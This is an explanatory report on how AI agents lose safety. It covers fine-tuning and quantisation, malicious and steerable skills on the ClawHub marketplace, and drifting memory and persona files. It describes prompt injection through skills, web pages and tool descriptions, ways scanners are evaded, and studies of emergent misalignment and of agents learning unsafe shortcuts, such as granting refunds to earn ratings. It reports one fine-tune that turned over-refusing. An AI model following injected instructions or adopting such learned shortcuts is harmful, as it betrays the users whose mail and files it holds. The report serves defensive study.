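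Djuhera and colleagues also tested two telecommunications models that other researchers had published. On one general test, the worse of the two gave harmful answers to 88.5% of requests. Its makers had taught a plain pre-trained model to follow instructions without including any safety examples, so it had never been trained to refuse. A user like Nora cannot easily tell such a model from one that has lost its refusals, since both arrive as a chat assistant with a familiar name.

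### An audit of public fine-tunes

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Han and Takahashi's audit, from November 2026, covers models that people had published for others to use. In January 2026 the researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for descendants of four popular models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters. A keyword filter cut these to 1,298, and a language model checked what each one's documentation covered. The researchers then picked a varied panel by hand from the better-documented models and kept two families, one descended from Llama and one from Qwen. They also tested small groups of larger models.

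The panel is not a random sample, so its averages do not describe Hugging Face as a whole. It includes several models that people deliberately modified to remove refusals, alongside ordinary fine-tunes for coding or conversation.

The audit drew 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks and scored each model from 0 to 100 on four axes. *Safety* is the share of harmful requests and attacks that the model resists, and *cyber* is the share of requests for hacking help that it resists. *Excessive refusal* measures how often the model accepts harmless requests that sound dangerous. *General* covers knowledge and reasoning. The audit used about 60% of the prompts to build a repair patch and the other 40% to score the models. Three language models graded each answer by majority vote.

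The table shows how far each group's average differs from the developer's own instruct model. A negative number means that the group did worse.

| Group | Models | Safety | Cyber | Excessive refusal | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen, 1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama, 8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen, 27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

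The 4.9-point safety loss in the first row overstates the effect of fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi include the plain pre-trained Llama model among the eight, and it scored 17.5 points worse because it never had the instruct model's safety training. Excluding that model reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points. Aegis-SFT-DPO, which scored 14.2 points worse, accounts for most of the remaining loss, and the median loss among the seven is only about 2 points. Aegis's author had trained it on a content safety dataset, but the damage seems to have extended beyond safety. When the researchers asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it replied with a question about the next full moon. Another of the seven, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6.2 points better on safety than the instruct model.

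The four models in the smaller Qwen group show no average loss of safety, but their results differ widely. A coding model lost 13.5 points, while a tool-use model gained 18.5. The tool-use model also did 29.7 points worse on excessive refusal, so it appears to have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind. As a group, the four models refused many more harmless requests than the original model.

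The 8B Llama group is the most relevant to Nora, but its average is the most misleading because two of its four models were unsafe by design and a third was a specialised safety model. The only ordinary fine-tune, a coding model, lost 13.3 points on safety and 14.9 on cyber. One model is too few to generalise from, but the result agrees with what Djuhera and colleagues found at the same size.

All of these scores are rough. In Han and Takahashi's check on answers from patched models, all three judges gave the same label only 22% of the time. In one case the majority recorded a successful attack although the answer began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist". Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between seeds, which is larger than most of the group averages. Every model in the audit also received the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which Nora's harness might not include.

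The audit also examined *model cards*, the documentation pages published with models. Of the 1,298 cards for small models that passed the keyword filter, 147 (11%) mentioned safety, as did 324 of 2,322 (14%) for descendants of the 8B Llama model. The filter looked for terms about training methods or safety, so the cards it discarded probably didn't mention safety. If so, only about 5% of all 2,688 small models have cards that mention it. A mention of safety doesn't mean that anyone tested the model, and it can even record that the author deliberately made the model less safe. Han and Takahashi conclude that these notes are a poor guide to how a model will score.

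### Repairing a fine-tune

The most effective repairs happen during fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. They tested six of the many remedies developed in the field of continual learning. The best overall, Dark Experience Replay, stores some safety prompts with the raw scores z that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty, λ‖f(x) − z‖², which grows as the model's new scores f(x) on those prompts move away from the old ones. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the new task.

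Alssum and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it on harmless maths problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, 66.0% of attacks succeeded. With Dark Experience Replay, which reuses stored safety examples during fine-tuning, only 0.5% did, while the share of maths problems the model solved fell slightly, from 24.8% to 22.0%. The method needed only 250 stored examples for this task. On a coding task, it reduced attack success from 46.4% to 0.5%. These are older models with fairly thin safety training, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones.

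The main side effect is excessive refusal. In a harder test, in which a tenth of the training data was harmful, the model with Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous after the maths task, against 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With another remedy, Learning without Forgetting, the model refused only 3.0% and was nearly as safe. This method needs no stored safety examples, because it keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, attacks on the model trained this way succeeded 55.6% of the time, a sharp increase.

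Only the person doing the fine-tuning can use these methods. Djuhera and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data also works well. On the largest telecommunications dataset, it cut harmful answers from 22% to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. Nora's hobbyist could have done this with little extra work, but she cannot do it afterwards without the training data and the hardware.

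Han and Takahashi designed their patch for people in a position more like hers. To build it, they run the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activity at the end of each prompt. For each layer, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful average and scale the result to length one to get a direction v. The patch then changes a weight matrix W by ΔW = λv(vᵀW). This strengthens the part of the layer's output along v, by 20% when λ = 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged. The patch loads like an adapter, needs no training, and can be applied to other fine-tunes of the same original model.

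On the small Llama models, the patch raised safety by 8.5 points on average and cyber by 2.9, while excessive refusal got worse by 2.1. At 8B, the safety gain was only 1.3 points, and excessive refusal got worse by 4.4. At 27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, but excessive refusal got worse by 7.6 and general ability fell by 2.5. Three of the small Llama models did worse overall with the patch than without it. The safety gain on the small Llama models disappears when either of two of the three judges is used alone. The researchers recommend testing a model with and without the patch before any high-stakes use, and they plan to release the patches only after a review for misuse.

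In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) doubt that one fixed correction can suit every model. They trained pairs of adapters for fields such as medicine and law, one with safety examples and one without. The change that made a medical adapter safe was almost unrelated in direction to the change that made a legal adapter safe. They therefore trained a neural network on many such pairs to convert an unsafe adapter into a safer one. The network cut average attack success from 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters they downloaded from a public site.

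For this repair, Arazzi and colleagues attached their adapters to plain pre-trained models, which had no trained refusals to restore, so all of the safety had to come from the adapter. Attack success averaged 69.8% for adapters trained without safety examples and 1.4% for those trained with them, so much depends on whether the adapter's author includes such examples. Someone also has to train a separate converter for each original model. Nora has a finished 4-bit model and no separate adapter, so she could not use this method directly.

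### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Refusal tests can miss another kind of damage. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code. It also did not appear when the user had requested the insecure code for teaching purposes, so the apparent intention behind the flaws seems to matter.

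Later work has reproduced the effect and begun to explain it. Menon (2025) repeated the training on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Reddy and colleagues collected clearly misaligned answers from that model and from Betley's original Qwen model. To test whether the insecure code pushed the weights in the same direction as those answers, they compared randomly chosen pairs of training examples, one insecure and one secure. The insecure example matched the misaligned answers more closely 86.5% of the time for Mistral but only 60.4% for Qwen. Chance would give 50%. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of narrow bad training lead to a similar internal representation of general misbehaviour. They argue that models learn this broad change because it is more stable than a narrow one.

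None of these results suggests that training on good prose would have the same effect, so Nora's fine-tune is probably not at risk from this. A hobbyist who trained a coding model on carelessly collected examples might see the effect. The misbehaviour appears in answers to ordinary questions, so a test that uses only harmful requests might miss it.

### Merges and stacked adapters

There is less evidence about merging, and much of it comes from attempts to use merging to repair a model's safety. Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE, which finds layers where fine-tuning has moved the model away from the developer's safety training. In those layers, it blends the fine-tune's changes with those of a second model trained only on safe answers, for example in a 0.7 to 0.3 ratio. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut harmful answers on the largest dataset from 22% to 5.2%, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points.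 Alssum and colleagues tried MagMax, which compares two sets of changes and keeps the larger change to each weight. It reduced the attack success rate after maths fine-tuning from 66.0% to 16.0%, but the model's success rate on the coding task fell from 20.7% to 14.6%.

A merge can therefore pass on safety when someone picks one of the source models for its safety and tests the result. A hobbyist who merges two models for their writing style does neither, and merging can also dilute a safe model's training with changes from a less safe one. Han and Takahashi's public audit cannot show how often this happens, because it included only fine-tunes and adapters.

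Users can also load several adapters at once, and the software adds their changes together: W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. Whoever makes an adapter normally tests it without the others. Han and Takahashi's patch, itself a small adapter applied on top of other people's changes, gives some idea of what can happen. It raised one Llama model's overall score by 6.5 points and lowered another's by 2.0. On one of the 27B models, part of the patch did not fit, so only the rest took effect. An adapter that is safe on the original model may not be safe on an altered one, just as Nora's invoice skill stopped being safe when she installed another skill beside it.

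### Quantisation

Quantisation uses no new training data, but it changes almost every weight slightly. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. In one group of weights, for example, these might run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. If a fine-tune moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, rounding both to 0.3 erases the change. If it moved a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, rounding them to 0.3 and 0.4 makes the change five times as large. These errors tend to cancel out across billions of weights, which is why compressed models still work, but ordinary rounding is done without regard to which weights matter for refusals.

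The amount of compression seems to matter. Fraser and colleagues (2025) cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2024) suggesting that models at 2 bits are more vulnerable than models at 4 or 8 bits. Fraser and colleagues loaded their own models at 4 bits for fine-tuning, and safety fell only slightly in the control experiment, where the Llama model learned from its own answers. This is indirect evidence that 4-bit storage probably does not destroy refusals by itself. However, they did not compare the same model at 4 and 16 bits, so they could have missed a small loss.

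Nora's copy probably keeps most of the refusals the hobbyist's fine-tune still had, but compression cannot be relied on to restore any that the fine-tune lost. Any testing the hobbyist did was probably on the uncompressed version. The redistributor was the first person who could have tested the file Nora runs.

### What usually survives

| Change | What usually survives | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
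| Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data | Most refusals, with losses from none to severe | High that losses occur; low for predicting the loss in a given model |
| Fine-tuning a plain pre-trained model without safety examples | Very little, since there were few refusals to begin with | High |
| Fine-tuning on narrow but harmful material, such as insecure code | Sometimes not even good behaviour on unrelated questions | High that the effect is real; low on how often hobbyists cause it |
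| Adding safety examples or penalties during fine-tuning | Nearly all refusals, often with more refusals of harmless requests | Moderate; much of the evidence comes from older models |
| Patching a finished fine-tune | Some or most refusals return, with side effects that vary by model | Moderate for the average; low for a given model |
| Merging models | Depends on the source models and the method | Low for ordinary merges; moderate for merges designed as repairs |
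| Stacking adapters | Unpredictable without a test of the combination | Low |
| Quantising to 4 bits | Probably most of the refusals the model still had | Low to moderate; the evidence is indirect |
| Quantising to 2 bits | Probably less than at 4 bits | Low |

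## Tools, skills and the marketplaces that supply them

A model with all its refusals intact can still follow a bad skill, because it takes the skill's text as guidance on how to do its job. Nora got her three skills from the marketplace ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills there in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. Very few people look closely at any one skill, so most checking is automated.

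### From publication to action

The author of Nora's skill for summarising web pages needed only a GitHub account to publish it. In early February 2026 the account had to be at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. Some marketplaces require even less. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that authors do not sign in at all on skills.sh, which lists a skill once somebody installs it with the site's command-line tool. Skills.sh then fetches the files from the author's GitHub page, whereas ClawHub stores and distributes its own copy.

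Holzbauer and colleagues found that 44.1% of ClawHub's skills came with scripts as well as written instructions, compared with 12% to 16% of skills from the other sources they searched.

When Nora installs the skill, the software copies the folder to her computer. Once the model matches the skill's short description to the task, the harness loads the full instructions into the model's context (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). The skill author's text can then direct the agent much as Nora's own request does.

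If the instructions call for a script, the script runs with whatever access the agent already has. For Nora, that includes her email and her documents folder. The skill format has a field that looks like a list of permissions but restricts nothing. According to Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Maliciousness*, a skill's author uses it to name tools the agent may use without asking, and in at least one major agent every other tool stays available too. Of 6,061 skills they could check, only 770 used the field, and 59% of those left out something the package could do. The field also has no term for reading passwords or other credentials.

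Before installing a skill, Nora can see its author, version and audit result. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* calls audits strong signals but "not a guarantee that a release is risk-free". She gets little help from other users. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. After installing, she may see even less, because OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts by default.

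### Malicious, careless and steerable skills

A malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. One example posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address. Such skills seem rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, or 0.16%, and attributes 54.1% of the activity to a single actor. The researchers confirmed these by running skills in a closed environment, but they ran only the 4,287 that already looked suspicious, so the true number is probably higher.

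Carelessly written skills are much more common. They aren't meant to cause harm, but they handle passwords badly, run unsafe commands or give the agent more access than the task needs. The security company Snyk found flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills, according to TechInformed's *openclaw adds virustotal scanning for clawhub skills*. Experienced authors make these mistakes too. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. Its author had not properly disclosed that it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, and it had no clear check on who could send them.

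Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, measuring malice separately from exposure, the risk that comes from what a skill can do. The scanner flagged 5.4% as malicious or suspicious, but 49% had notable exposure. Of the 1,621 skills with the highest exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malice. Exposure is not always a fault, since a skill for sorting email has to read email. The scanner, which was built by the researchers' own company, gave the same verdict in only 84% of 89 repeat scans. The researchers also read in full 140 skills that it had rated benign and found no missed threats.

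Other skills work as described but still let outsiders steer the agent. Nora's web-page skill has to read pages that strangers wrote, and one of those pages could contain instructions for her assistant. The danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages out. Pandey and colleagues found this combination in 628 skills, about one in ten. Nora's assistant already has access to her mail, so a skill that only reads web pages could complete the combination, even though its author may have made no mistake.

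Tool servers create a similar opening. A *tool server* is a program that offers functions to an agent, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It gives the model a written description of each tool, which the model may treat as an instruction. Whoever runs the server can also change the description after the user has approved the tool. Koc and colleagues report that SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, warned of manipulated tools for 5,084 of 67,453 ClawHub skills and of excessive tool permissions for 9,641. Nobody has checked how many of these warnings point to a real weakness.

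A stranger can also take control of a legitimate skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub addresses that anyone could have claimed. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers registered the account names to keep attackers out. ClawHub's skills avoid this risk because ClawHub distributes its own copies.

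### The attacks on ClawHub

Antiy dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from one account. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and announced its findings on 1 February. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

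The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that asked users to install a helper program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not open. Mac users pasted a command that downloaded a program for stealing saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Many skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency or YouTube, and 17 claimed to connect to Google's email, calendar and document services, the kind of help Nora wants.

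VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, described the same problem on 2 February. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) gives the example of a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine flagged. The package held almost no code, but its written instructions sent the user elsewhere to download the malware.

Larger counts soon followed, but they do not all measure the same thing.

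| Count | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Total examined | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | All skills on ClawHub at the time |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Not stated | Packages from ClawHub's whole history, including removed ones |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | Koi's findings as the marketplace grew |

Antiy's count is highest partly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already taken down. All 1,184 packages came from 12 accounts, and one account had uploaded 677 of them, so the totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers. The share of skills that Koi found to be malicious fell from about 12% to 8% between its two counts, even though the number more than doubled. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That would require a registry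 of only about 4,000 skills, so Cisco may have combined a later count with an earlier total.

ClawHub's maintainers began by removing skills by hand. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills. The site automatically hides any skill that more than three people report, though Antiy gives the threshold as three. On 5 February, 60 malicious packages with a combined 14,285 downloads were still available.

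Later that month OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, using a language model to assess the instructions as well as the files. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks the download if it is malicious. It also rescans active skills every day. The maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

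Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. In a third, the author had added 22 megabytes of filler to a file, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had publicly reported that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

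The other two skills made money through the agent's ordinary behaviour. One offered financial advice, but first fetched a list of products from its publisher's server and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The five cases prove that malicious skills got through, but they don't show how many others did. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI agents, including one from Koi, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

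On 1 June ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose scanner had checked most of ClawHub's skills by the end of May. Later in June, 23 skills published by outsiders were found to have names that made them look official, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief. There was no evidence of malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed the skills within days.

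Attackers have also used other marketplaces. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that has distributed fake copies of popular coding skills since July. In late November, one was still on skills.sh with three security audits marked as passed.

### What scanners catch and what they miss

ClawHub uses three kinds of scanner to review skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware and addresses with a bad reputation. Static analysis searches the files for risky patterns, such as a command that deletes data or a password written into the code. SkillSpector uses a language model to judge whether the instructions request too much power or hide what they do. Another language model then weighs these results and information about the publisher, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

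The scanners rarely flag the same skills. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot of 67,453 skills from 31 May, 35,600 were flagged by at least one scanner, and 82% of those by only one. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawHub had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the skills ClawHub had judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. This makes sense, because malware is usually in the files and excessive power is usually in the instructions. But the verdicts are ClawHub's own and partly depend on the scanners, so these figures cannot show how often the scanners are right.

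Xiong and Zhang tested that against human judgment. They chose 180 skills for review from 276 whose files exactly matched an archive from March. Two people with experience in software security read each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a much broader category than malware.

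| Scanner | Concerning skills it caught | Its warnings that reviewers agreed with | Acceptable skills it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

The reviewers found a concern in about 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed. If Nora's skills were like those in the sample, a careful reader would want a closer look at roughly one in four of those that passed every scanner. The sample was small and included only skills that had not changed since March, so the rates may differ for the rest of the marketplace.

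Scanners also flag many harmless skills as malicious. In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues found that the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% for one scanner on skills.sh to 41.9% for one on ClawHub. They took 2,887 flagged cases from outside ClawHub and compared each skill with the rest of its author's GitHub project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two reviewers also read 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all benign. The comparison would miss some malicious skills, because an attacker could build a convincing project around one. It cost about one cent per skill, but it does not work on ClawHub, where skills come without a surrounding project.

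These results are compatible with Xiong and Zhang's. Few skills are malicious, but many contain something a careful user would want to know about. A single label such as "suspicious" covers both, so Nora cannot easily tell from it whether a skill's author is malicious or just careless.

No scan at publication can detect some faults. A skill can direct the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, and the owner of that address can change them later. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, describes how a security company tried this in June 2026. The company got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces, where it passed every check, and then replaced the instructions behind the link. Rescanning the package daily may not help, because the package itself has not changed.

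Attackers can also change a package after publishing it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers Zenity Labs research on people who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. A daily scan is more likely to catch this kind of change.

Running a skill in a closed environment reveals some behavior that reading it misses, but only for the tasks someone tries. About half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' study could run commands on the computer, but only one in twelve did so during a test. Some packages contained a setup script that rewrote the agent's configuration, but the test never ran it because the skill's instructions didn't mention it. ClawHub does not run skills when it reviews them.

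A scanner also has no information about which other skills Nora has installed, or whether she would want an invoice skill to upload files. OpenClaw's *security audits* describes the main test as coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. Nora's web-page skill would probably pass, since a tool for summarising web pages is supposed to read text from strangers.

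### Lessons from older software stores

Package registries such as npm and PyPI, which supply code to programmers, have dealt with similar problems for years, as have browser extension stores and phone app stores. The table shows their usual practice, though individual stores vary.

| | Package registries | Browser-extension stores | Phone app stores | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | An account, usually with an email address | An account, sometimes with a fee | Identity check, often with a fee | A GitHub account |
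| Review before publication | Little or none | Automatic, with some human review | Automatic and human | Automatic since February 2026 |
| Signing | Varies; authors can often add proof of origin | The store or browser maker signs | Required | Proposed |
| Limits on access | None by default; code runs with the user's access | The browser enforces permissions | The phone enforces permissions and asks the user | An optional list that removes prompts |
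| Removal after discovery | The registry removes the download | The store can often disable installed copies | The store can often disable or remove installed copies | The marketplace removes the download |

ClawHub most closely resembles a package registry. Both let almost anyone publish, and both struggle to remove harmful material once people have copied it. Koc and colleagues cite research that found malicious PyPI packages still available on mirror sites after they had been discovered. Similarly, in the coding-skill campaign of 2026, the attacker's original account was gone by 26 November, but 487 public GitHub projects still contained the malware, including 413 copies of other projects.

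Identity checks make it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name. ClawHub's one-week rule did little to prevent this, since an attacker could create accounts in advance. Stronger checks would also exclude some honest people. Nora's skill authors may be hobbyists, and some would stop sharing their work if they had to publish their legal names.

Signing mainly protects a package on its way from author to user. A valid signature shows who issued the package and that nobody has altered it since, but malicious authors can sign packages too. In the coding-skill campaign, the attacker included a genuine, correctly signed program and used it to load a malicious file. Signing would help Nora most if someone tried to replace an honest author's skill with a fake.

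A store that reviews skills before publishing them takes on much more responsibility, because it then decides what users can install. That responsibility continues after approval. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, also cited by Koc and colleagues, found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's behaviour on their own servers after it was approved. The company in Hoppe's account used much the same gap.

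Human review is also expensive at ClawHub's scale, though the growth figures suggest it is possible. ClawHub gained about 350 listings a day between March and June, so at 15 minutes each, eleven people working full time every day could read the new ones. Updates would add to the work. Koi, however, believes manual review cannot keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. It would be cheaper to read only the riskiest skills. Pandey and colleagues suggest starting with dangerous combinations, such as access to credentials together with a way to send data out, which they found in 397 of the 6,309 skills they examined.

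Permission prompts return part of the decision to the user. They work only if people read them, and Pandey and colleagues point to evidence that people get used to such warnings. Enforced permissions are more useful because they limit a carelessly written program even when nobody notices the mistake. Earlier researchers found that developers of phone apps and browser extensions usually ask for more access than they need. Skill authors more often declare less than their package can do, and unlike an app, a skill that leaves out a permission still works just as well.

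Remote removal is the most powerful way for a store to correct a mistake. A phone store that can disable an app on every device can protect users who haven't heard about the problem. It can also remove software that users want to keep, and it needs a permanent connection to their devices. ClawHub can block a download, but Nora would have to delete her own copy. Even that might not be enough, because some early malicious skills set up a scheduled task that kept running after the user removed the skill.

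ClawHub does much of the work of dealing with malicious skills. It scans them, blocks downloads, controls official-looking names and bans accounts. It does far less about carelessly made ones. OpenClaw asks people who find a weakness in a third-party skill to report it to the publisher, and its *Security + Moderation* advises users to "install only content you understand and trust". Nora would find that advice hard to follow for a package that contains code. Whether the marketplace would also have to pay for any harm is a separate legal question.

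These measures have already made ClawHub somewhat less open. At the end of May its review labelled 37.8% of skills suspicious, including the maintainer's television controller. It also labelled a browser tool malicious because the tool's author promoted it as a way around tests that keep bots off websites, although it might not harm the person who installs it. In Pandey and colleagues' study, about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were tools for attacking computer systems, which security professionals also use for testing. Hiding a skill after a few user reports is quick, but a handful of people could use those reports to get a rival's skill hidden.

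Enforced permissions would keep the marketplace more open than strict review would, since anyone could still publish. They would also help with skills written in good faith that outsiders can steer, because the limits hold whatever instructions the agent reads on a web page. The people who maintain the harness would have to do most of the work. They would also have to confine the command line, because about half of all skills can use it and it gives access to almost everything else on the computer. OpenClaw already has a sandbox that can do this, but Nora would have to turn it on.

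## Memory and standing instructions that users write themselves

The strangers who published Nora's skills could have tested them first, but nobody could have tested her assistant's memory or standing instructions in advance, because they took shape only once she began using it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes how OpenClaw loads both from files in every session. The agent updates these files on its own, and the owner can edit them directly. Nora can read them at any time because they are plain text, though she may never think to.

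### How a note changes later behaviour

Suppose that in March Nora asks her assistant to answer one impatient client the same day. The agent may record this in a daily note. OpenClaw loads the notes from today and yesterday when a new session starts, and the agent can search older ones by meaning or keyword. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness runs a turn that the user doesn't see, reminding the agent to write down anything important, and then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary.

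OpenClaw uses a background process called dreaming to move notes into long-term storage, favouring those that come up often and in answer to varied questions. The harness loads the resulting file in every session. Another file holds the user's preferences, written as commands without dates. For example, a request about one client in a busy month could end up there as "reply to clients the same day". OpenClaw's maintainers advise recording when such a note applies and when it expires, but they don't require it.

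Memory and standing instructions don't alter the model's weights. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the model's output as y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), where x is the new request, M(x) is the set of notes retrieved for it, and θ is the weights. The same model can therefore answer the same request differently when M(x) changes.

Outsiders can also plant notes in an agent's memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) cites a campaign in which malicious skills on ClawHub altered agents' memory and persona files. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that stored material can become "silently authoritative", meaning that the agent later treats a passing remark as established knowledge. OpenClaw now records where notes came from and keeps untrusted ones out of long-term memory. This does little to keep out the agent's own mistaken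 conclusions, because notes derived from its work still qualify for long-term memory.

### Persona files

Standing instructions are text that the harness puts in front of every conversation. In OpenClaw, the file AGENTS.md holds operating rules and SOUL.md describes the agent's personality. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a starting text for new users, encourages the agent to have opinions and to check before taking public actions nobody requested. The template ends by inviting the agent to rewrite the file as it learns, and asks the agent to tell the user when it makes changes.

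Not every user starts from the same text, because another version of OpenClaw's template has different wording for the line about outside actions. Other programs use similar files. In Hermes, another open agent program, SOUL.md comes first in the model's instructions and completely replaces the built-in identity, according to Nous Research's *Use SOUL with Hermes*. A user who writes a new file therefore has to restore any useful caution that the built-in text contained.

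OpenClaw's personality guide recommends SOUL.md for voice and style and AGENTS.md for rules. But the model receives both as text in the same prompt, and style instructions can affect its decisions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini five ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, with each of two persona files. One file described a careful agent, and the other described a concise, decisive agent that used few caveats. With the decisive file, the score for favouring immediate action rose from 3.0 to 6.0, and the score for acknowledging uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0. The test was small, and another model did the scoring. Still, a user who only wanted shorter answers could easily write a file like the decisive one.

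### Experiments with growing memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues introduced the term *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), they had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and save the strategies it learned. Adding those strategies to its prompt cut its refusal rate for malicious code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of these requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent presumably tried to comply but failed.

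The same researchers also tested whether agents learn bad shortcuts from feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings for reassuring people, and it then recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Across seven leading models, the unsafe rate averaged 71.8%, compared with zero when the models had no memory. These results show that models will follow a misleading history, but the researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the test didn't measure how often ordinary use produces one.

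They also tested an agent under conditions closer to ordinary use, simulating 100 customer-service conversations and asking it ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent remained stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. One simulated history with ten test questions is weak evidence about timing. But if the pattern is common, an agent that has behaved well for weeks could become unsafe after a single conversation.

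Zhao and colleagues tested a broader explanation, that a record of completed tasks teaches an agent to act and contains few examples of declining. They let agents build up memories only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks the agents carried out. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, to check whether a longer prompt alone caused the change.

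| Model | Before | With memories | Longer prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

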